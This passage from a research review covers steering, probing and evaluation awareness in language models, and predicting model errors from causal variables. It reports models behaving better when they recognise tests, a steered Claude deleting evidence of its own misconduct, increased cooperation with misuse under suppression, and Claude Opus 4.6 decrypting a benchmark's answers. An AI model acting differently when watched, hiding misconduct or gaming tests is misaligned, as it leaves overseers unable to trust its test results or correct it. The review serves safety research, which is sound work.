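The team concludes that the direction mixes hallucination with the format of the list. It does not fully transfer to the numbered format, although it keeps about two thirds of its effect at the highest strength shown. But the numbered format also changes the writing order by putting the element's visible text before the selector, whereas JSON puts it after. The model may therefore have already written "Search" when steering begins, so the direction could be right but applied too late. Comparing the formats at the end of the prompt would help separate these explanations, because the model has not written anything by then in either format.

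*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss, with one type of probe dropping 8.1 points of AUC when the researchers switched to a minimal prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes robustness to changed inputs as a difficult problem for both probes and language models used as classifiers.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a possible reason in four models, including the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They ranked attention heads by their effect on the answer, and separately by how consistently they represent a relation such as "opposite of" across formats. In the Qwen model, the two top-ten lists had no heads in common. Directions built from the influential heads steered more strongly when the format stayed the same, while those from the consistent heads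 had a weaker but steadier effect. The best steering direction in one format may therefore be a poor choice for an agent whose prompt will change.

Even with a fixed format, an agent's prompt changes at every step. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a direction can mark a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, and that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points. A probe for a web agent therefore needs separate tests on early steps, late steps, and new formats.

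## Frontier models that represent being tested

The prompt of a language-model agent describes files, web pages or emails, and it also contains clues about whether the whole situation is real or a test. Developers judge how a model will behave in use largely from how it behaves in tests, so it matters whether "this is a test" is a decision-relevant feature. Suppose a model takes a harmful action with probability $p_1$ when it represents its situation as a test and $p_0$ when it doesn't, and it represents a share $q$ of the test scenarios as tests. The rate that developers measure is

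$$p_{\text{test}} = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0.$$

If $q$ is 0.8, $p_1$ is 0 and $p_0$ is 8%, the measured rate is 1.6%, but the rate is 8% in similar real situations that the model does not mistake for tests.

Researchers call this feature *evaluation awareness*, and they call it *verbalized* when the model writes that it may be in a test. A model can encode the feature without mentioning it, and mentioning a test doesn't always change how the model acts.

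### Decoding test awareness

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built its probes by subtracting a model's average activations in deployment contexts from its average activations in testing contexts. Six training sets and 80 layers gave 480 probes. It compared these with random probes that had matching statistics and with simple classifiers given only the prompt's length or its special tokens. The classifiers are an important control because test prompts often differ from real ones in length and format, and a probe could succeed by detecting those differences.

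*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a strong signal for the feature across 35 open-weight models, with the best layer typically a little before the middle of the network. But adding the same kind of direction at a single layer hardly affected behavior in the three models tested, changing AUC by at most 0.017. As in the grid world, this is only weak evidence that the models don't use the feature, because later layers can still get the information from the prompt.

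*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as an evaluation and once as deployment. In five models, probes worked best in the middle or late layers. In a sixth, Nemotron3-49B, probes at the last token worked only in the first few layers, so they may be detecting the wording of the prompt.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

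Apollo Research, an outside organization that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to evaluation awareness (Fortune, 2025). The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's safety report on the model, describes an attempt to measure this effect by examining the model's internals.

The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early snapshot of the model with the final one. They mainly used *honeypots*, invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong. Between the two snapshots, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased more on the honeypots than any other feature. They measured it on the prompts alone, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

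A second method looked for differences in the output scores. If $z_{\text{new}}$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the final model and an older model give to each possible next token, the amplified scores are

$$z = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that has a score of 1 in the final model and −1 in the older one gets a score of 3. Amplification made the model identify honeypots as tests more often and earlier in its answers. In one scenario, only the amplified model did so. The tendency was therefore present in the final model's output probabilities even when its text did not show it.

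To find out whether the feature affects actions, the researchers steered against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were features from the autoencoder, with labels such as "fictional content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between two prompts, such as one in which the assistant is being tested and one in which it is having a conversation.

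| Scenarios | Mentions of a test, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, but most either left the rate of misaligned actions unchanged or raised it to between 1% and 5%. Each percentage point is a single prompt, so small differences between directions mean little. Ten random features from the autoencoder also reduced the mentions somewhat, but they produced no misaligned actions in roughly 1,000 responses, so the increase in misaligned actions is unlikely to come from disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction.

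The control is less complete for the four prompt differences because their lengths varied, while the random features had the same length as the other autoencoder features. The researchers also tuned the strengths to produce the largest visible effects without garbling the output, so the percentages do not estimate how often the model would misbehave in use.

In one honeypot, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct before an inspection. The unaltered model refused without mentioning a test. It deleted the evidence when the testing-versus-conversation direction was suppressed. Removing a remark about testing cannot explain this change, because the unaltered model made no such remark. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made it take every available action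 without considering the ethics, or may have impaired its reasoning.

The researchers also ran 50 longer scenarios in which another model plays the people and systems around Claude. Suppressing either the fake-content feature or Claude's representation of the difference between fictional and real scenarios increased several kinds of concerning behavior, well beyond the range seen when suppressing random features. Most of the increase came from Claude complying with harmful instructions, and it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

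### Predicting behavior without steering

To test whether the features matter at their ordinary values, Anthropic ran each of the 100 honeypots ten times without steering and checked whether four of the features predicted if a response would be aligned. It used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few responses without such a mention remained. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted alignment weakly, but better than chance. Predictions based only on activations from the prompts were even weaker.

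The feature could have a large effect on behavior even if it predicts misaligned responses poorly. If it is strongly active on almost every honeypot, it could prevent misaligned actions on all of them and still vary too little to predict which responses go wrong. The activations on a prompt are also the same in all ten runs, so they can't predict which of those runs go wrong. A better test would use scenarios that range from obviously artificial to indistinguishable from real use.

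### What else suppression may change

The test directions may overlap with directions for something else, such as refusal. Suppose a steering direction is

$$v = a\,t + b\,e,$$

where $t$ encodes being tested and $e$ encodes a tendency to refuse unethical requests. Subtracting $v$ weakens both. The model then mentions tests less because of $t$ and misbehaves more because of $e$, even if evaluation awareness has no effect on its actions. Random directions do not control for this, because they seldom overlap much with $e$.

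*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) raises this objection and cites evidence that steering vectors for unrelated properties can make a model's refusals easier or harder to bypass because the vectors overlap with its refusal direction.

Anthropic could not rule this out but considered it less likely, because the paired prompts do not mention good or bad behavior and the features do not seem to represent ethics. However, a feature's label does not reliably indicate everything the feature affects. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that in gpt-oss-20b, the open-weight model from the grid-world studies, steering with sycophancy features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming features.

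One useful control would be to remove the component of $v$ along a known refusal direction and repeat the experiment. Another would be to apply the original $v$ to harmful requests that the model does not represent as tests. If the model still became more compliant, something other than test awareness would have to be responsible.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and later models

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic matched the random control directions more closely to the test-related ones by also deriving them from differences between paired sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Of four test-related directions, only the one for testing versus conversation clearly increased misaligned behavior in the long scenarios, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The resulting rate of misaligned behavior was higher than the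 unaltered Opus 4.5's but lower than the unaltered Sonnet 4.5's.

In tests of research sabotage, blackmail, framing someone for a crime, sycophancy and helping to deceive users, misaligned behavior stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed. Suppression also had no significant effect on the model's performance on two sets of biology questions, so there was no sign that the model deliberately does worse when it recognizes a test of dangerous knowledge.

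The blackmail result may partly reflect an incomplete edit. Suppression nearly eliminated written mentions of a test, but an *activation oracle*, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, still found signs of unspoken awareness in a fairly high share of responses. This measure may overstate awareness, because a response counted if the oracle's description of any one of 50 sampled tokens suggested awareness of a test. If the oracle wrongly suggested awareness for 2% of tokens, independently of one another, then $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of responses would count even if the model had no awareness.

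Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in cooperation with misuse. Opus 4.6 may assist misuse more readily in realistic conditions than the tests suggest. Alternatively, assessing whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case the feature would also protect against misuse outside tests. Measuring how active the feature is during real attempts at misuse would help decide between them.

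Later results are similar in size. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that suppressing evaluation awareness again increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. It also reports that misaligned behavior rose with evaluation awareness across six steering conditions. In Sonnet 4.5, less awareness had gone with more concerning behavior. If the summary is right, a loss of awareness is a poor explanation for Mythos Preview's increased cooperation with misuse. For Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception and important omissions was slightly larger than for earlier models, though Anthropic still judged it modest.

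By September 2026, the published evidence had shifted from suppression toward reading activations. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an AI investigator searched transcripts with a tool that translates activations into sentences. In some cases, the model represented a situation as a test and behaved well without ever mentioning it. In others, it represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorized action anyway, so evaluation awareness does not guarantee good behavior. These cases are weak evidence of how often either happens, because most came from an early snapshot and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged as concerning.

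In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). A score of 6 means that the decoded activations connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The score comes from a judge model that only reads the decoded text, so it doesn't establish that the awareness caused the choice. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

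### Models trained to act differently when tested

Suppression is easier to check on a model that researchers have trained to behave differently in tests, because they know that the dependence exists. Tim Hua and colleagues studied such a model in 2025. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, steering their model along a direction for evaluation versus deployment made it act more as it does in deployment, even when the prompt still contained a sign of evaluation. Steering can therefore work when behavior depends on the feature, which is a better reason to try it on Claude than any probe's accuracy. Anthropic's researchers took the prompts for two of their four Opus 4.6 directions from this work, but those two directions had little effect on Opus 4.6.

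*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker more often when its prompt suggests an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero on every dataset. Even the best steering method tried had a weaker effect. Claude's behavior could therefore depend on the feature more than small steering effects suggest.

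Adding that the model was in deployment also had a much weaker effect than denying that there was an evaluation, probably because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A direction that contrasts testing with deployment may therefore differ somewhat from the direction for "this is a test".

### What Anthropic concludes

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's avoidance of misaligned behavior is "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness". It adds that this does not require strategic deception, since recognizing a test could remind the model of its ethical principles. It also infers that the model became better behaved for reasons other than evaluation awareness, because suppressing that awareness increased misaligned actions more in the earlier snapshot than in the final model, although it was present in both.

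They find further reassurance in a comparison with older models. Even with the most effective suppression, Sonnet 4.5 took misaligned actions on 8–9% of the honeypots, against about 11% for the unaltered Claude Sonnet 4. However, only Sonnet 4.5 had the feature suppressed. Sonnet 4 may also have behaved better because it recognized tests, so suppression could have raised its rate too. And if the edit to Sonnet 4.5 was incomplete, its measured rate is too low. The recommendation to build more realistic tests does not depend on which error is larger.

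In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects". Modest effects from suppressing evaluation awareness are evidence about how altered models behave in test scenarios, but they do not directly measure how behavior differs between tests and real use.

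### Telling the model that it is being tested

Researchers can also change what the prompt says about testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a honeypot saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single scenario, which peralice chose because the same kind of change had been the most informative in earlier work.

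The added line also hints at what the benchmark measures, which may matter more than the fact of being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study of six models at OpenAI, gave agents long tasks that included warnings, restrictions or obstacles. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated produced no significant change. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. A probe for whether the model is being tested could therefore be perfectly accurate and still miss the feature that matters, the model's belief about what the test measures.

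Recognizing the objective can also make a model's test results less reliable as evidence. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a benchmark of hard web searches and decrypted the answers instead of finding them on the web. A model has reason to decrypt a benchmark's answers only if it has identified the benchmark, so the recognition very probably determined the action.

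Hsu and Arnesen also compared the evaluations with similar decisions in production, which none of the suppression experiments did. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations, so these tests made the agents look less safe than they were in use. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective for the test. In the formula for the measured rate, the lower success rates correspond to a $p_1$ higher than $p_0$, the reverse of what the honeypot experiments suggest for Sonnet 4.5. So knowing that a model represents its situation as a test is not enough to predict whether it will behave better or worse in use.

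## Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs from causal variables

The suppression experiments on Claude measured how edited models behave. Causal knowledge can also be tested by using it to predict what an unedited model will do on inputs unlike those analyzed. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They located the variables a language model uses to solve a task, then used them to predict which of its answers would be wrong after the prompt's wording, language or format changed.

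### Five tasks and ten changes to the prompt

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Earlier research had proposed a causal model for each of the five tasks.

| Task | Variable | Changes to the prompt | Accuracy, original prompts | Accuracy after each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name that appears only once | Whether it came first or second | Chinese names; new template | 98% | 83%; 71% |
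| Say whether a price is within a bracket | The two boundary checks | New currency symbol; typos | 96% | 91%; 80% |
| Name a city's country | The country | Japanese template; different examples | 90% | 86%; 78% |
| Answer a multiple-choice question | Position of the answer | New option labels; a misleading extra option | 65% | 60%; 55% |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passage; new template | 97% | 96%; 92% |

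None of the changes affects how the task should be solved. The team chose changes that lowered accuracy, because an error predictor can't be tested without errors. "Off-distribution" here means different from the prompts used to find the variables, though Llama may well have seen similar text in training.

Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The measure was AUC, with right answers expected to score higher than wrong ones.

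### Copying a variable into solved prompts

The first method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the new prompt has produced a usable value of the variable:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the part of the activations that carries the variable $V$.
2. Run the model on the new prompt $x$, and save the activations at that place.
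3. Copy them into $k$ of the solved prompts, $b_1, \dots, b_k$, one at a time.
4. Count how often the patched model gives the answer that the causal model predicts.

The score is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network}(b_i \text{ with } V \text{ copied from } x) = \text{causal model}(b_i \text{ with } V = \bar v)\big],$$

where $\bar v$ is the value that $V$ is expected to have on the new prompt. This is the same kind of average as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). IIA judges a location by averaging over many pairs of prompts, whereas this score judges a single new prompt by averaging over the solved ones. A value that works only alongside particular names or places will fail in some of them. (Another version of the score uses the probabilities of the expected words instead of counting matches.)

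Suppose that in the new prompt, Li Bai and Du Fu were working at the library and Du Fu decided to give a book to someone. The model answers "Li Bai", the first name, so $\bar v$ is "first". The experimenter copies the position variable from the second mention of Du Fu into four solved prompts.

| Names in the solved prompt | Who gives | Original answer | Expected with "first" | Patched answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
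| Anna, Tom | Anna | Tom | Anna | Anna |
| Maria, Paul | Paul | Maria | Maria | Maria |
| James, Ruth | James | Ruth | James | James |
| Emma, David | Emma | David | Emma | David |

Three of the four patched answers match, so the score is 0.75. Answers with lower scores are more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues allow $\bar v$ to come from either the new prompt or the model's answer to it, and this choice determines which errors the score can detect. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Du Fu". If $\bar v$ comes from that answer, it is "second". When the activations still carry "first", the patched answers disagree with $\bar v$, and the low score signals an error. When the activations also carry "second", the patched answers agree with $\bar v$, and the wrong answer gets a high score. Taking $\bar v$ from the prompt reverses the two results, but it requires knowing the right answer,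 which one could then compare directly with the model's. For names and prices, a short program can supply the right answer, so those tasks are useful for testing the idea, but an error predictor is of little use for them.

### Reading the variable instead of copying it

*Value probing* avoids the repeated runs. The experimenter trains a classifier to read the value of $V$ from the located activations, using only prompts that the model solved. On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the likeliest value:

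$$f(x) = \max_i \tau_i(h_V),$$

where $h_V$ is the located part of the activations and $\tau_i$ is the probability that the classifier gives to value $i$. A reading of 97% "first" and 3% "second" scores 0.97, while a reading of 55% and 45% scores 0.55.

The team hoped that activations outside the familiar range would also get low scores. This is doubtful for a linear classifier with two values, because its confidence rises with a point's distance from the boundary, even if the point resembles neither group.

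For comparison, the team used confidence scores, based on the probabilities of the words in the model's answer, and ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They trained one probe at the last token of the prompt, a common choice that needs no causal knowledge, and another on the causal variable, which helps separate the benefit of the location from the benefit of the method.

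### Strong results on most changes

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for 8 of the 10 changes, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table shows results for four of the changes, using the best of four versions of the confidence score.

| Change | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Probe on causal variable | Probe at last token | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
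| Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.611 | 0.806 | 0.607 | 0.767 |
| New currency symbol | 0.856 | 0.777 | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.631 |
| Misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.770 |
| Longer Harry Potter passage | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.828 | 0.830 | 0.931 |

With Chinese names, counterfactual simulation separates right from wrong answers almost perfectly, while value probing does little better than the probe at the last token. With longer passages, the model's own confidence predicts correctness better. The two probes score almost the same in the last two rows because the causal variable in those tasks is at the last token.

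Scores on the original prompts were a poor guide to which method would work best on unfamiliar ones. On the original price prompts, the last-token probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. With the new currency symbol, the probe fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. The probe on the causal variable also fell, from 0.955 to 0.693, so probing a variable that the model uses was not enough. A probe trained there on right and wrong answers can still learn whatever happened to accompany errors in the original prompts.

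In the country task, the prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in another. With examples from Vietnam, Llama's accuracy was 89%, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation were about equal, at 0.933 and 0.932. With the more disruptive examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the confidence score to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. One possible reason is that the model sometimes repeats "Suriname" while its activations at the city's name still represent the right country, an error that comparing the variable with the answer would catch.

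An AUC of 0.86 can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. On the longer passages, Llama was wrong only 4% of the time. If a threshold caught 80% of the errors and also flagged 20% of the correct answers, only about one in seven flagged answers would be wrong. The method also takes considerable compute, since checking an answer against 16 solved prompts requires 16 additional runs.

The team also tested whether better swaps give better predictions. Locations with a higher IIA generally had a higher AUC on the original prompts, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some early-layer representations had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, the look-ahead mechanism was usually present in the forgotten chess puzzles.

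### A partial replication on computer code

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged, with a single "yes" or "no", whether each program was correct. The main task was to predict when that verdict was right. The team trained the predictors on one of three programming languages (Python, C++ and Java) and tested them on another.

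| Predictor (AUC) | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on all activations | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042, a small but statistically significant lead. For gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. Value probes on random parts of Qwen's activations, with the same number of dimensions, reached only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, so the location DAS found matters. For Qwen, reading the variable worked as well as copying, unlike with Chinese names, where copying worked far better.

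Moving from programming contests to practical tasks that use software libraries was harder. All of Qwen's trained predictors fell to between 0.453 and 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, while confidence scored 0.552. In the opposite direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, close to confidence at 0.669.

Campos and colleagues also found an exception to the link between IIA and prediction. In the gpt-oss layers where over 90% of swaps worked, value probing scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in new languages. It did somewhat better in two earlier layers where only 54–64% of swaps worked. A variable can therefore control the verdict without indicating whether the verdict is right.

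The causal model in this study has a single variable, the verdict, and doesn't describe how the language model judges a program, which may be why the results are weaker than those for names and prices. The predictors mostly identified problems on which the language model judges badly. When ranking verdicts on different programs for the same problem, Qwen's trained predictors had an AUC of only about 0.62 in new languages. The causal methods also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct.

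### Predicting which word problems a model can solve

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, made predictions without a causal model of the task. They studied 13 language models that could usually solve "44 + 22" but often failed when the same problem was written in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

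For each model, the team compared a problem $x$ with a version $x'$ in which plus and minus had switched places. They estimated the effect of patching each unit as

$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $M$ measures how strongly the model prefers its answer to $x$ over its answer to $x'$. This *attribution patching* estimates the effects of all units at once instead of patching them one by one. The 1% of units with the highest average attribution on digit problems made up the "numeric circuit". The team then measured how much this circuit contributed to the model's answer on each problem in words.

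Models solved problems more often when they relied more on the circuit. This correlation was significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, with a median of 0.38. When the circuit contributed little, the answer was almost always wrong, but a large contribution did not guarantee a right answer. Actual patching confirmed the general result. The method therefore predicts failure more reliably than success, which makes sense if the circuit is necessary for most of these problems but not sufficient.

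On Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit predicted errors at least as well as probes trained on digit problems. The model's next-word uncertainty predicted them slightly better than the circuit in English and much better in Spanish and Italian, but the circuit added information in all three languages.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition to predict whether a model that solves a math olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. The first baselines reached 58% accuracy with a probe and 69% with confidence signals, compared with 50% for guessing. These baselines do not test causal variables, but they show how much room there is to improve on simpler methods.

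### Predictive features with the wrong causal role

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behavior. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found evidence against this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property, so a network could learn to count brackets or to check the nesting. The two rules give different answers on a string such as ")(".

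The team looked for attention heads that mark the places where more brackets have closed than opened. Networks with heads that did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the new ones. But ablation showed that some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, so they were a good sign of which rule a network had learned even though they didn't help carry it out.

Li and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same task, so they could predict a rule from a feature that tends to develop alongside it. But Huang and colleagues predicted individual errors within one model, where a feature that is always present cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

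A few one-layer bracket networks classified the new strings by their first bracket alone, although they did not do this on ordinary strings. Any analysis that used only ordinary strings, including an intervention, could easily have missed this rule.

### How far causal evidence generalizes

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that claims about a model's internals generalize only as far as the causal evidence and assumptions behind them allow. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions, with refusal as an example.

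| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusals | Refusal is decodable there | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing those activations changes the refusal rate | The change affects refusal in the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new attempts to bypass refusals |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse one harmful prompt | A claim about that prompt | The same change will work on other prompts |

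Even a successful intervention therefore supports a claim only about the conditions tested. To extend the claim to other conditions, a researcher has to assume that the relevant parts of the mechanism stay the same, or test whether they do. Several explanations may also fit the same evidence. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them. The ball and the paddle were likewise indistinguishable during the toy Pong agent's training.

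This argument is compatible with the bracket experiments, because a correlation can support predictions about similar networks without showing how any of them works. It also applies to the results of Huang and colleagues, who needed the test on Chinese names to establish that the position variable mattered for those names, because DAS on ordinary names had not established it. The code experiments show that extending a finding to new inputs can also fail.

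Other results suggest that how well a direction generalizes does not always predict its causal effect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most domain-specific truth directions made Llama-8B more truthful on 1,024 new factual questions, while domain-general ones made it less truthful. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that steering mainly promotes outputs that the context already supports, and that the most effective directions vary between contexts. Removing predictive but causally ineffective directions from probes improved median steering by 29% and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%.

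### Factuality directions that reverse during a conversation

The context can also change what a direction represents. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model conversations written in advance and measured

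$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, a^+) - \phi(q, a^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a^+$ is the factual answer to question $q$ and $a^-$ is the other answer. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores become −1 and 2, it adds −3, and the probe now labels the wrong answer as factual.

A probe might detect only which answer the model is supposed to give. To reduce this risk, the team included training prompts that told the model it was "opposite day" and to give wrong answers. The probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about chakras but had changed little for general science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions and only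 from 99% to 95% on the general ones.

An error detector based on this probe would therefore fail on the questions the model most often got wrong, and testing it on general questions would not reveal the problem. In a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, the probe's readings reversed each time the model switched sides. They changed much less after the model wrote a science-fiction story, which suggests that the role the model plays matters more than the topic. The readings changed little in the smallest model tested, which had 4 billion parameters.

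The probe read activations after the answer, so these reversals do not show that the direction influenced the model. In a separate experiment, the team steered the model before it answered. A direction that made it more likely to say "yes" in a short prompt made it more likely to say "no" after the chakra conversation. In a conversation about consciousness, the same kind of steering kept roughly its original effect. Huang and colleagues did not include a long conversation among the ten changes they tested, so it is unclear whether their causal variables would be more stable than this probe.

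### From single answers to an agent's actions

No published work appears to test counterfactual simulation on an agent that acts over many steps. Campos and colleagues suggest that future work use their predictors in agents. In the closest work, Brown and Young forecast agents' choices in unfamiliar environments from the agents' training histories instead of their activations.

One difficulty is goal misgeneralization. For the maze-solving mouse, the causal model would need a variable for the position of the cheese and another for what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner. Nobody has located the second variable in that network.

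Errors can also begin many steps before they become visible. Aghzal and colleagues point out that an agent's failure depends on both the model and an environment that changes at every step. A coding agent that misdiagnoses a bug early on may then carry out the wrong repair flawlessly, so checking only the later steps would miss the mistake. Small prediction errors also compound. A method that predicts each action correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, will predict a whole sequence of 20 actions correctly only about 36% of the time.
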